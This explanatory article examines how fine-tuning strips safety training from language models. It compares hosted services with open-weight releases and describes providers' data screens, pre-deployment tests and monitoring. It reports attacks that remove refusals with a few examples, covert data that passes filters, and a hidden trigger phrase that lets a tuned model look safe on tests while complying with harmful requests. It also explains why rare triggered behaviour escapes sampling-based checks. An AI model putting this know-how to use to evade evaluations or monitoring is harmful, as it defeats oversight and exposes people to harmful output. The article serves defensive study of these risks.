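# Preserving Safety When Models Are Fine-Tuned: Hosted Services and Open Weights as Threat Models

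## What fine-tuning does to safety training and what a threat model states

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, task-specific dataset, such as a company's support conversations or worked maths problems. It adapts a general model cheaply, but it can also undo some of the developer's safety training. A model that used to refuse requests for malware may write it after fine-tuning. Safety erosion is this loss of refusals or other safe behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

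The options for limiting erosion depend on who runs the training. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model, keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and serves the tuned model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can then train, change and run the model. Managed open-weight training falls between the two, because a company charges customers to train an open-weight model on its service but lets them download the tuned model. The developer makes the base model, the provider runs the training service, the customer supplies the data, and the deployer puts the tuned model into use. One firm can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023.

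### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, determine those probabilities. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets their values, which store everything the model has learned, including when to refuse. Open weights are weights that the public can download. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* reports that more than half of the commercially available foundation models of 2025 had open weights.

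Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. Each training example pairs an input x with a target response y, and the standard method, supervised fine-tuning, looks for weights θ that make the target responses likely. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log P(y | x; θ)

with the sum running over all the examples. The training software works out which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, takes a small step, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step, the batch size is the number of examples behind each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Refusals appear nowhere in this formula unless the dataset happens to contain some. A step that fits the customer's examples slightly better and weakens a refusal on the way counts as pure progress.

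Moving every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people use a shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + UV

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, U is d × r and V is r × k, where the rank r is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8. The correction then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a provider can store a hundred customers' versions and one shared base model in about 354 GB. The same savings help anyone who wants to train the refusals out of a downloaded model.

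Models learn to refuse in a stage after the main training. A developer can fine-tune on harmful requests paired with refusals, the kind of dataset that *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending hosted services, takes as its starting point. Developers also use preference methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of responses that human raters prefer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. All of these methods change the same weights that a customer's fine-tuning will change later, and the model has no separate safety component that the later training would leave alone.

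*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several partial explanations of why fine-tuning weakens refusals so easily. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a response, or a sparse set of parameters, or the model may revert towards what it learned from its pre-training data, which far outweighs the safety data. Other work points to features of the fine-tuning data, such as its similarity to the examples used in safety training. These explanations could all be true, but a defence based on one of them protects only as far as that explanation is correct.

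### How researchers measure erosion

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. A judge, human or automatic, gives each response a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if not, like the indicator in *Gradient Immunity* (2026), and the rate is the average over the n requests:

attack success rate = (1/n) Σ judge(response to request i)

A success rate means little unless the reader knows which judge scored the answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran four automatic judges over the same 100 harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21, and two other toxicity classifiers flagged 17 and 27. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, flagged all 100. The same answers could therefore give a success rate from 17% to 100%.

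Defences are also measured on task performance, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. In the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ask that the tuned model stay harmless and that its accuracy on the customer's task stay close to what it would be without a defence.

A model can also become less safe with little change in its task accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, a round of safety training and then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of short texts, with a varying share of harmful examples mixed in. Harmful responses rose substantially with that share, but classification accuracy hardly changed, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

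### The 2023 experiments

Several groups found in autumn 2023 that fine-tuning could remove safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this on a hosted model and an open-weight one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's official recipe. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate below is the share of responses that scored 5, in effect an attack success rate with a strict threshold.

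| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples, not openly harmful, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

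The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the equivalent run on Llama-2 took five gradient steps. The examples in the third row contained no toxic wording, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

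None of the test requests appeared in the harmful training data, so the models had generalised from a handful of cases to almost everything. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by the same team, concluded that fine-tuning removes the safeguards on behaviour the model already had and adds no new behaviour. That seems right for these runs, because ten examples are far too few to teach a model eleven categories of wrongdoing.

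The 31.8% in the benign rows counts policy violations, which include political campaigning and tailored financial advice as well as malware, so it does not measure danger. Malware and fraud were still among the categories that eroded most consistently. Benign fine-tuning can erode safety, but how much depends on the data and the training settings. On Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the erosion worse. Huang and colleagues saw little change in harmfulness when they trained on the sentiment data alone, but they had chosen a small learning rate for that task partly because it kept harmfulness down.

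### Honest, careless and malicious customers

An honest customer uploads benign data, but the tuned model still loses some of its safety. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model for a school app and does not realise that the tuning has also removed safety measures. A careless customer uploads a dataset that contains some bad data, perhaps because it consists of scraped conversations that nobody read. A malicious customer tunes the model to remove its refusals.

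Huang and colleagues describe all of these cases with one variable, p, the harmful share of the dataset. Fine-tuning is benign when p = 0 and harmful when p > 0, whether the harmful data is included deliberately or by accident. They judge accidents to be more common. Besides the obvious motive for deliberate harmful fine-tuning, they suggest that a customer might want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's servers.

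A provider cannot tell from the share p which kind of customer it is dealing with. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which He and colleagues selected the existing benign examples that most resembled harmful data in the model's internal terms, and found that training on them degraded safety. A malicious customer can therefore submit a dataset with p = 0. The customers differ in how they respond to a safeguard. An honest one will take advice about learning rates and accept an extra test before launch, and a careless one probably will too, once somebody points out the problem. A malicious one will study the same advice for ways around it.

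### Who chooses the data and who chooses the procedure

All of these cases fit one line of notation:

θ' = A(θ₀, D)

Here θ₀ is the starting model with its safety training in place, D is the fine-tuning data, A is the training procedure, and θ' is the tuned model. The procedure A covers the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the learning rate, the number of steps, whether to train all the weights or a LoRA correction, and anything the provider mixes into the data.

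A data-only attacker chooses only D, and the provider controls A. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this attacker control over the content and share of the harmful examples and assumes the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters. In practice, customers may control part of A, since services differ in the settings they expose. OpenAI's service in 2023 let customers set the number of epochs. With the ten examples that were not openly harmful, raising that number from three to ten took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 7.3% to 87.3%.

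An attacker who holds the weights chooses both D and A and can also edit θ' directly, without any training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) specifies that this attacker sets the training data, objective, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. The defender can only prepare θ₀ before release. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive any later changes to the weights. Some proposals assume an attacker whose access falls between hosted fine-tuning and full control of the weights. *Gradient Immunity* assumes a release in which the attacker controls all the training but cannot reach a small set of safety-critical weights.

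Although Llama-2's weights are open, its column in the table measures an attack that changes only the training data. Qi and colleagues kept to default training procedures so that the results would also apply to hosted services. A real attacker who holds the weights has more options. Henderson and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that getting round the guardrails was as easy and cheap for closed models as for open ones. That was fair for those two models in 2023, but OpenAI and Google have since added filters on uploaded data, which nobody can do for weights that have already been downloaded. According to Huang and colleagues, these filters limit the plain form of the attack, though more covert forms can get past them.

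### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and what the defender controls and when. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful defence. *A Few Steps Further* assumes an attacker who wants a model that fulfils harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can succeed against that attacker by making the model lose its capabilities under harmful training. A damaged model may still be enough for an attacker who only wants something offensive to show a journalist.

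An attacker has access either to D alone or to both D and A. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines knowledge as what the attacker knows about the downstream task and its data, the training configuration, and the defences in place. Knowing the defences can matter a great deal. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues played an attacker who expects a safety test after training, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a hidden trigger phrase was present. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger.

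The attack budget is the data, training steps, compute and number of attempts that an evaluation allows the attacker. It has a natural upper limit because, as *Gradient Immunity* points out, an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, and protecting the released one would then matter less.

The main families of defence differ in when they are applied. An alignment-stage defence changes the model before anyone else fine-tunes it, a training-stage defence changes the fine-tuning procedure, and a post-training repair changes the weights afterwards. A hosted provider can use all three, while the developer of an open-weight model can rely only on what it did before release. A threat model should also state what the defender knows. Many defences assume the defender has harmful examples to train with, and Huang and colleagues insist that these differ from the attacker's.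 *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* objects that such examples are hard to collect when nobody knows what the attack will look like.

Whether adding examples of refusals to a customer's data "preserves safety" depends on the attacker, the budget and the harmfulness rate one is prepared to accept. Qi and colleagues tried this method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 openly harmful examples in the upload, adding 100 refusals cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the ten examples that were not openly harmful, ten refusals cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With an honest customer fine-tuning on Alpaca, 1,000 refusals cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. All three final rates are well above that of the untouched model. These results apply only if the provider assembles the final training set, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the refusals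 out.

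## Who controls each step, from hosted services to downloaded weights

The formula θ' = A(θ₀, D) covers only training, but a hosted provider also runs the tuned model for the customer's users, and can test it beforehand and switch it off later. A fine-tuning job therefore has seven steps at which someone can protect or damage safety: the choice of base model, the data, the training objective, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs), the test before deployment, serving (running the model and returning its answers), and withdrawal (taking the model out of use).

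### One job on a closed service

Suppose a retailer wants a support chatbot that writes in its house style, so it fine-tunes one of OpenAI's closed models on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes how this process worked in May 2026.

The retailer first picks a base model from Microsoft's list, which at the time had seven closed OpenAI models and four open-weight ones. It can also start from an OpenAI model it has already tuned. Safety erosion could then build up over several tuning jobs, so a provider that wants to catch it has to consider the whole series of uploads, not just the latest one.

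Next the retailer uploads its data. Foundry checks the format and file size and refuses jobs with fewer than ten examples. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to influence the model's responses noticeably, which is sensible advice about teaching a model a task. But the minimum does nothing for safety, since ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

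For the training objective, Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards answers that a grader scores highly. Not every model supports all three. The retailer can exclude particular messages from the supervised loss by giving them a weight of 0, but it can't write its own loss. If Microsoft mixed refusals into the training set or added a safety term to the loss, the retailer couldn't remove them.

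Microsoft and its customers share control of the hyperparameters on Foundry. Customers can set the batch size (up to 256), the number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier, for which Microsoft suggests values from 0.02 to 0.2. Qi and colleagues found that all three affected how much safety a model lost. An attacker on Foundry therefore controls slightly more than the data. A provider worried about this could narrow the permitted ranges, but that would hurt honest customers whose tasks need wider ones.

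The retailer can pause a job and deploy a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Microsoft runs safety evaluations before making that checkpoint available. Microsoft also lets ordinary Foundry users start jobs, but only owners can deploy the results. Each customer can appoint its own owners, so this restriction may stop a careless employee but won't stop a malicious customer.

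After deployment, the model runs on Microsoft's platform, and the retailer's application sends requests to it. The retailer can delete the model. Microsoft can also retire it, which would leave the retailer without a copy.

### Four arrangements

The retailer's job would be quite different with an open-weight model. The table shows who controls each step under four arrangements. In the column for partly protected weights, the developer releases a model but keeps some of its parameters out of the user's reach, as *Gradient Immunity* assumes. "Weight holder" means whoever has downloaded the model.

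| Step | Closed hosted fine-tuning | Managed open-weight training | Partly protected weights | Full open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Customer picks from the provider's list | Customer picks from the provider's list, but can download the same models elsewhere | Developer decides what to release and what to protect | Weight holder picks any published model |
| Data | Customer supplies it; provider can screen it and add to it | Customer supplies it; provider can screen what reaches its servers | Weight holder | Weight holder |
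| Training objective | Provider sets the menu | Customer, who may write the loss | Weight holder, for the parameters within reach | Weight holder |
| Hyperparameters | Customer sets a few; provider sets the limits and the rest | Mostly customer; provider may fix the method, such as LoRA | Weight holder, for the parameters within reach | Weight holder |
| Test before deployment | Provider can insist on one | Customer, unless the provider tests before it allows a download | Weight holder | Weight holder |
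| Serving | Provider | Provider or customer | Weight holder, perhaps with a component that the developer runs | Weight holder |
| Withdrawal | Provider can switch the model off | Provider can close the account but can't recall a download | Developer, if the model can't run without a component the developer controls | Nobody |

The columns describe a particular model on a particular service, so one company can appear in several. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines put the full weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and also offered it for fine-tuning on its own paid service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Anyone who dislikes a rule on the paid service can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

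A developer keeps some legal control after a full release. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers its released weights and any modified version of them. It prohibits uses such as making weapons, malicious code and scams, and prohibits removing the model's built-in safety measures for those purposes. A company that deploys Inkling in a product has reason to comply because it can be identified. An anonymous downloader has much less reason to, and the policy gives Thinking Machines no technical means of stopping one.

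### Tinker and other managed services

When Thinking Machines launched its fine-tuning service, Tinker, it described a managed service for open-weight models that runs on the company's own clusters and lets customers control the algorithms and data. This is hosted fine-tuning in form, because the customer has an account, sends data to a company's servers and pays for the computation.

Tinker's division of labour is closer to that of an open-weight release. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* (November 2025 version) assigns the datasets, loss functions, training loop and evaluations to the customer. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. One command sends a batch of examples to the server, which computes the gradients, another updates the weights, and a third asks the model for sample answers. Thinking Machines promises to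 perform "the exact computation you specified", which leaves no room for a safety term the customer didn't ask for. The company did make one choice itself, which was to use LoRA instead of training all the weights. It gave a commercial reason, that LoRA lets several customers' jobs share the same machines.

Customers can even use a loss function that the host never sees. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to token i of the training text, and let the customer's loss be some function f of these numbers:

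L(θ) = f(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ))

The server computes the ℓᵢ and sends them to the customer's machine. That machine applies f and works out how much the loss would change with each log-probability, gᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ. It sends only the numbers gᵢ back. The server then treats them as constants and takes the gradient of a simpler loss:

S(θ) = Σ gᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

By the chain rule, the gradient of S is Σ gᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), which is also the gradient of L. The server can therefore train on the customer's loss without having the formula for f. The extra pass raises the computation by half and can triple the time a step takes.

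A host that screens only the text can't tell whether the model will learn to imitate it or avoid it, because that depends on the sign of gᵢ. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning every gᵢ is −1, so training makes each target token more likely, whereas a positive gᵢ makes the token less likely. A preference method such as DPO uses both signs, since it raises the probability of the better response in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. The host also receives the coefficients, so it could check them along with the text.

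Giving customers this much freedom is useful because a menu of standard methods would not suit some of their work well. Among Tinker's early users, for example, a group at Berkeley ran experiments with its own reinforcement learning loop, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained an open-weight model on tasks for studying AI control.

The customer can also download the fine-tuned weights. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* gives the commands for exporting them to use outside Tinker, either as a small LoRA file that runs alongside the base model or as one merged model. The customer then has the same control as any other weight holder, and can continue training the model on another machine or publish it.

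Before a customer downloads the weights, the host can refuse them an account, inspect the training text that passes through its servers, or test the model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, and allow it to suspend an account immediately for breaking the acceptable use policy. When a contract ends, the company will normally try to keep the customer's stored weights available for export for 30 days. It does not do so if it ended the contract because of a breach, but a customer who has already downloaded the weights loses little.

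Thinking Machines' terms let customers download certain open models, but not the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. The company could therefore put a closed model on Tinker, let customers train it with their own loss functions, and keep the weights. Customers would then have much more control over training than Foundry gives them, but only the company could serve the model or withdraw it.

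The host's power over accounts also matters more for very large models. When Thinking Machines announced the general availability of its training service, *Tinker*, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The model's weights are public, but few people have the machines to train it. A service that trains it on request makes this affordable for honest researchers, and also for an attacker with a small budget. Refusing that attacker an account would be a real obstacle, whereas they could train a model that fits on one graphics card without the service.

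Thinking Machines has said little about vetting ordinary customers. Tinker began as a private beta with a waitlist. The company ended the waitlist when the service became generally available, on 12 December 2025 according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its announcement said that everybody could now use Tinker and did not mention vetting. Its later statements on vetting concern the release of future models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after Inkling's release, suggests giving vetted defenders early access to fine-tuning, so that they can build tools that detect and block misuse, and giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals. The company promises to publish access criteria later. Its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also set up a selection process, but for research grants.

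Other companies, including Together AI and Crusoe, sell managed training of open-weight models. Fireworks AI divides the work much as Tinker does. The customer's machine controls the data, losses, rewards and experiment logic, while remote machines run the model and the optimiser. Fireworks also lets customers train all the parameters, so if another host allowed only LoRA for safety reasons, that rule would bind only its own customers.

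### Whether the person training the model wants it to stay safe

The table shows who can apply a safeguard at each step. Whether they do also depends on their goals, which vary independently of who holds the weights.

A hospital might download an open-weight model and tune it to summarise patients' notes. It controls every step, as an attacker with the same weights would, but it wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. It can choose a small learning rate, mix refusals into the data, freeze some of the parameters and test the result before any doctor uses it. A closed provider could impose the same training-stage defences. They protect the hospital against accidental erosion of the model's safety for as long as it uses them, but an attacker will leave them all out.

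On a hosted service, a closed provider can impose a training-stage defence on every customer, including a malicious one. A provider that runs whatever computation the customer specifies leaves that decision to the customer, even though the provider owns the machines. Tinker users, for example, can add a safety term to the loss in a few lines of code, but a malicious user can omit it, just as they could if they had downloaded the weights.

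| | The party that sets the training procedure wants safety preserved | That party wants it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider sets the procedure and keeps the weights | Training-stage defences bind every customer | The provider is itself the attacker, and only the developer's earlier work or outside regulation can help |
| Customer or weight holder sets the procedure | Training-stage defences reduce accidents | Only preparation before release, or parameters out of reach, can help; on a managed service the host can also refuse the job |

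Researchers often test training-stage defences on a model such as Llama-2 because they need access to the weights. A good result means that a provider using the method could limit what a malicious customer achieves, or that a team like the hospital's could avoid an accident, but it does not mean that Llama-2 is now safe to release.

A customer and its staff can also want different things. The hospital may care about safety while the engineer who tunes the model has a deadline and skips the test. Separate permissions for training and deployment, like Foundry's, help here, and an organisation that tunes downloaded weights can set up the same separation itself.

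### What closed services still offer

Closed hosted fine-tuning gives a provider the most control of the four arrangements, but OpenAI, whose service Qi and colleagues tested in 2023, told customers on 7 May 2026 that it would wind down self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Tuned models remain usable until OpenAI retires their base models. The dates for the older base models come from the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and those for January 2027 come from the company's later schedule.

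| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a fine-tuning job can't start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs |
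| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, together with their tuned versions |

OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, so the wind-down isn't evidence that the company judged fine-tuning too dangerous to sell. The notice covers only the self-serve platform. OpenAI also says it may sometimes provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so a few tuned models could remain available longer.

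The shutdowns do show that a host can withdraw harmful tuned models without having to find them first. The October date applies to every tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's standard service, including any that a customer had secretly trained to comply with harmful requests. Nobody can withdraw all the tuned copies of Llama-2 that people have made since 2023.

Honest customers lose their models as well. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the four base models it will retire in January 2027, but by then customers will no longer be able to create self-serve fine-tuning jobs. A company that still wants a tuned model must find another host or move to open weights. If it moves to open weights, it also takes over the safety testing and monitoring its old provider could do, and some companies will probably not realise this.

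Microsoft kept selling fine-tuning of OpenAI's models after OpenAI closed its own fine-tuning platform to new users. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1 as generally available for tuning, with reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in private preview. By 2025, Google was selling tuning of its Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Amazon was selling tuning of its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. Most of the closed models these companies offered for tuning were smaller or older than their developers' best.

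### Is hosted fine-tuning nearly as risky as open weights?

In a Stanford policy brief, Henderson and colleagues argued that fine-tuning access makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one. Part of the safety case for a closed model is that outsiders can't alter its weights, so its refusals stay as the developer left them. A fine-tuning service lets outsiders do so by uploading data. In the team's experiments, the closed model did worse than the open one after both were trained on the same ten openly harmful examples.

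The filters that providers have added since then only partly address this, because covert data can get past them. The claim is also stronger if the closed model is more capable than the open one, because a successful attacker gets better help. A host that discovers the misuse can switch off the model but can't take back the answers the model has already given.

Thinking Machines takes the opposite view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company accepts that fine-tuning makes worse misuse possible than ordinary access to a model's answers does, but it argues that a fine-tuning service is still less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor usage, keep guardrails in place and revoke access.

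Monitoring can catch what a test before deployment misses. The model that Qi and colleagues trained with a hidden trigger phrase looked nearly harmless on the ordinary test, so a provider that tested only before deployment might have approved it. But to get harmful answers from a hosted model like this, an attacker has to send the trigger to the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor the request and the response. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can enter the trigger and get the answers in private.

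Safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter that checks its answers, remain in place after fine-tuning because uploads cannot change them. A host can also improve the filter after an attack, which protects every model on the service at once. Because the host can revoke access, it can also limit how many attacks a customer can try. A customer whose uploads keep failing the host's checks leaves a record and may lose the account, while someone who holds the weights can keep trying without anyone knowing.

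Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. The argument applies only partly to Tinker, because it assumes that the provider hosts the weights without releasing them. Tinker's customers can export tuned open models, and the company can't monitor or revoke anything after that. For Inkling, it could not rely on these controls even before an export, since the weights are public. The company seems to have understood this when it assessed Inkling for release. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, tested them for dangerous capabilities in areas including biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that they were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. This was the right kind of test, because anyone can remove the model's refusals once the weights are public.

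Which side is right depends partly on the kind of harm. If an attacker needs one answer, such as a set of instructions, monitoring that discovers the misuse a day later comes too late, and Henderson and colleagues are close to right unless the host blocks the job or the answer beforehand. If an attacker needs the model to work for weeks, writing scam messages or running an intrusion, the host has many chances to notice. It can then end the operation by closing the account, whereas an open-weight model would keep working.

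The protection a hosted service offers also depends on how much the host uses its powers. A provider that has the right to monitor its customers but rarely does offers little more protection than releasing the weights for download. Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments don't settle this, because they measured what the tuned models would answer but not how long a customer could have kept using them before OpenAI noticed.

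## Checking the training data, the finished model and its use

A hosted provider can check for harm in the data before training, in the tuned model before deployment, and in the requests users send afterwards. These checks let the provider reject a file, withhold a model or close an account, but they leave the training itself unchanged, so they work only if the provider notices a problem.

### Screening the data

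Microsoft automatically screens the customer's file while importing it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, the screen checks for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. It grades severity, so mild rudeness in a support transcript need not stop a job. If any content exceeds the permitted severity, the job fails, and Microsoft sends the customer a message that lists the categories and asks for corrected data. Microsoft does not charge for these failed jobs.

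Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have configured their own content filters elsewhere on the service. The check stores no training data and records only whether the model is deployable. That suits a hospital or a bank with confidential records, but the result alone would be little help in working out how a harmful model passed.

OpenAI also rejects unsafe files. Its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, does not explain how the company screens them, but a customer quoted the rejection message in a forum thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them.

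"Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples. This is reasonable, because any large collection of real conversations will contain some abuse, but it leaves room for an attacker. If the limit were 1%, a file of 10,000 examples could include 100 harmful ones, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023. The benign examples might weaken the effect but not necessarily cancel it.

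A filter that judges examples one at a time can also miss harm that appears only in the dataset as a whole, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025).

### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories before the customer can deploy it. They cover threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm. They also cover illicit acts, propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data.

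Each category has its own pass threshold. If f_c is the share of test examples that the model fails in category c, and t_c is the threshold, the model passes only if

f_c ≤ t_c for every one of the 13 categories

A model therefore can't offset dangerous answers in one category with safe answers in the others. OpenAI can also be stricter about some categories than about others. Its guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test examples.

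A customer whose model fails the policy test learns which categories it failed, and can use this to choose better training data. Instead of rejecting a model, a host could also try to restore its refusals through post-training repair. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the log of one job on OpenAI's service. Training took about 42 minutes and the policy test another 13, and the customer could use the model only after the test.

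Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, as it does with its base models. It scores the responses for the same four kinds of harm as in the data screen. If the rate of harmful content is higher than acceptable, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training run.

The evidence on how well OpenAI's checks work is mixed. Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the benign datasets that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety in 2023. The tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests on average than the original. This suggests OpenAI had added safeguards, although the researchers couldn't tell whether these operated during training or afterwards. But when a tuned model complied with a request for hate speech, its answer was sometimes more offensive than anything the original had produced.

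The checks did less well against deliberate attacks. Egler and colleagues used attacks from earlier research to make eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight evaded the defences in place at the time. Many of them looked fairly safe on a standard test and gave harmful answers only when a request matched the pattern in their training data.

### How a rare behaviour escapes a test

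Suppose a tuned model misbehaves on a fraction q of prompts, and the host tests it with n prompts drawn at random from the same population. The chance that the host sees no misbehaviour at all is

P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of a miss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The host would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce it to 5%, and about 4,600 to reduce it to 1%.

Even when a probe finds the behaviour, the model can still pass if the threshold allows some bad answers. The expected number of bad answers in 1,000 probes is one, a failure rate of 0.1%, so a host that tolerated a rate of 1% would pass the model. For the most serious harms, it would make more sense to treat a single bad answer as a reason to investigate further.

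The calculation also assumes that the bad prompts are as common in the host's test as they are in use. A customer who trains a secret trigger into the model can keep them practically absent from the test, as Qi and colleagues did with their hidden phrase. Sending more random prompts then helps very little, so the host has to look for clues in the training data or wait until somebody uses the trigger.

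### Monitoring requests after deployment

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company monitors requests to GPT-5 and later models, using classifiers to sort them by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

A customer whose product has many users can also send a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, with every request. OpenAI can then delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, or block that user without blocking the whole organisation. At present it may restrict identifiers linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it can't unblock them.

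Safety identifiers are optional, and the customer's application supplies them. They help when an honest company has a few bad users. A malicious customer could leave them out or invent a new one for each request, so OpenAI then has to rely on the record of the customer's whole organisation.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to tuned models. The classifiers are for GPT-5 and later, while OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning, which the company is winding down, covers only the three GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but the link it gives is to the 13-category test, which happens before deployment.

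OpenAI was monitoring at least some use of older models in 2025. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, they received an email saying that OpenAI had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of their test questions asked for political persuasion. They could not resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped those questions. A classifier that uses only the text can't easily distinguish a safety test from misuse.

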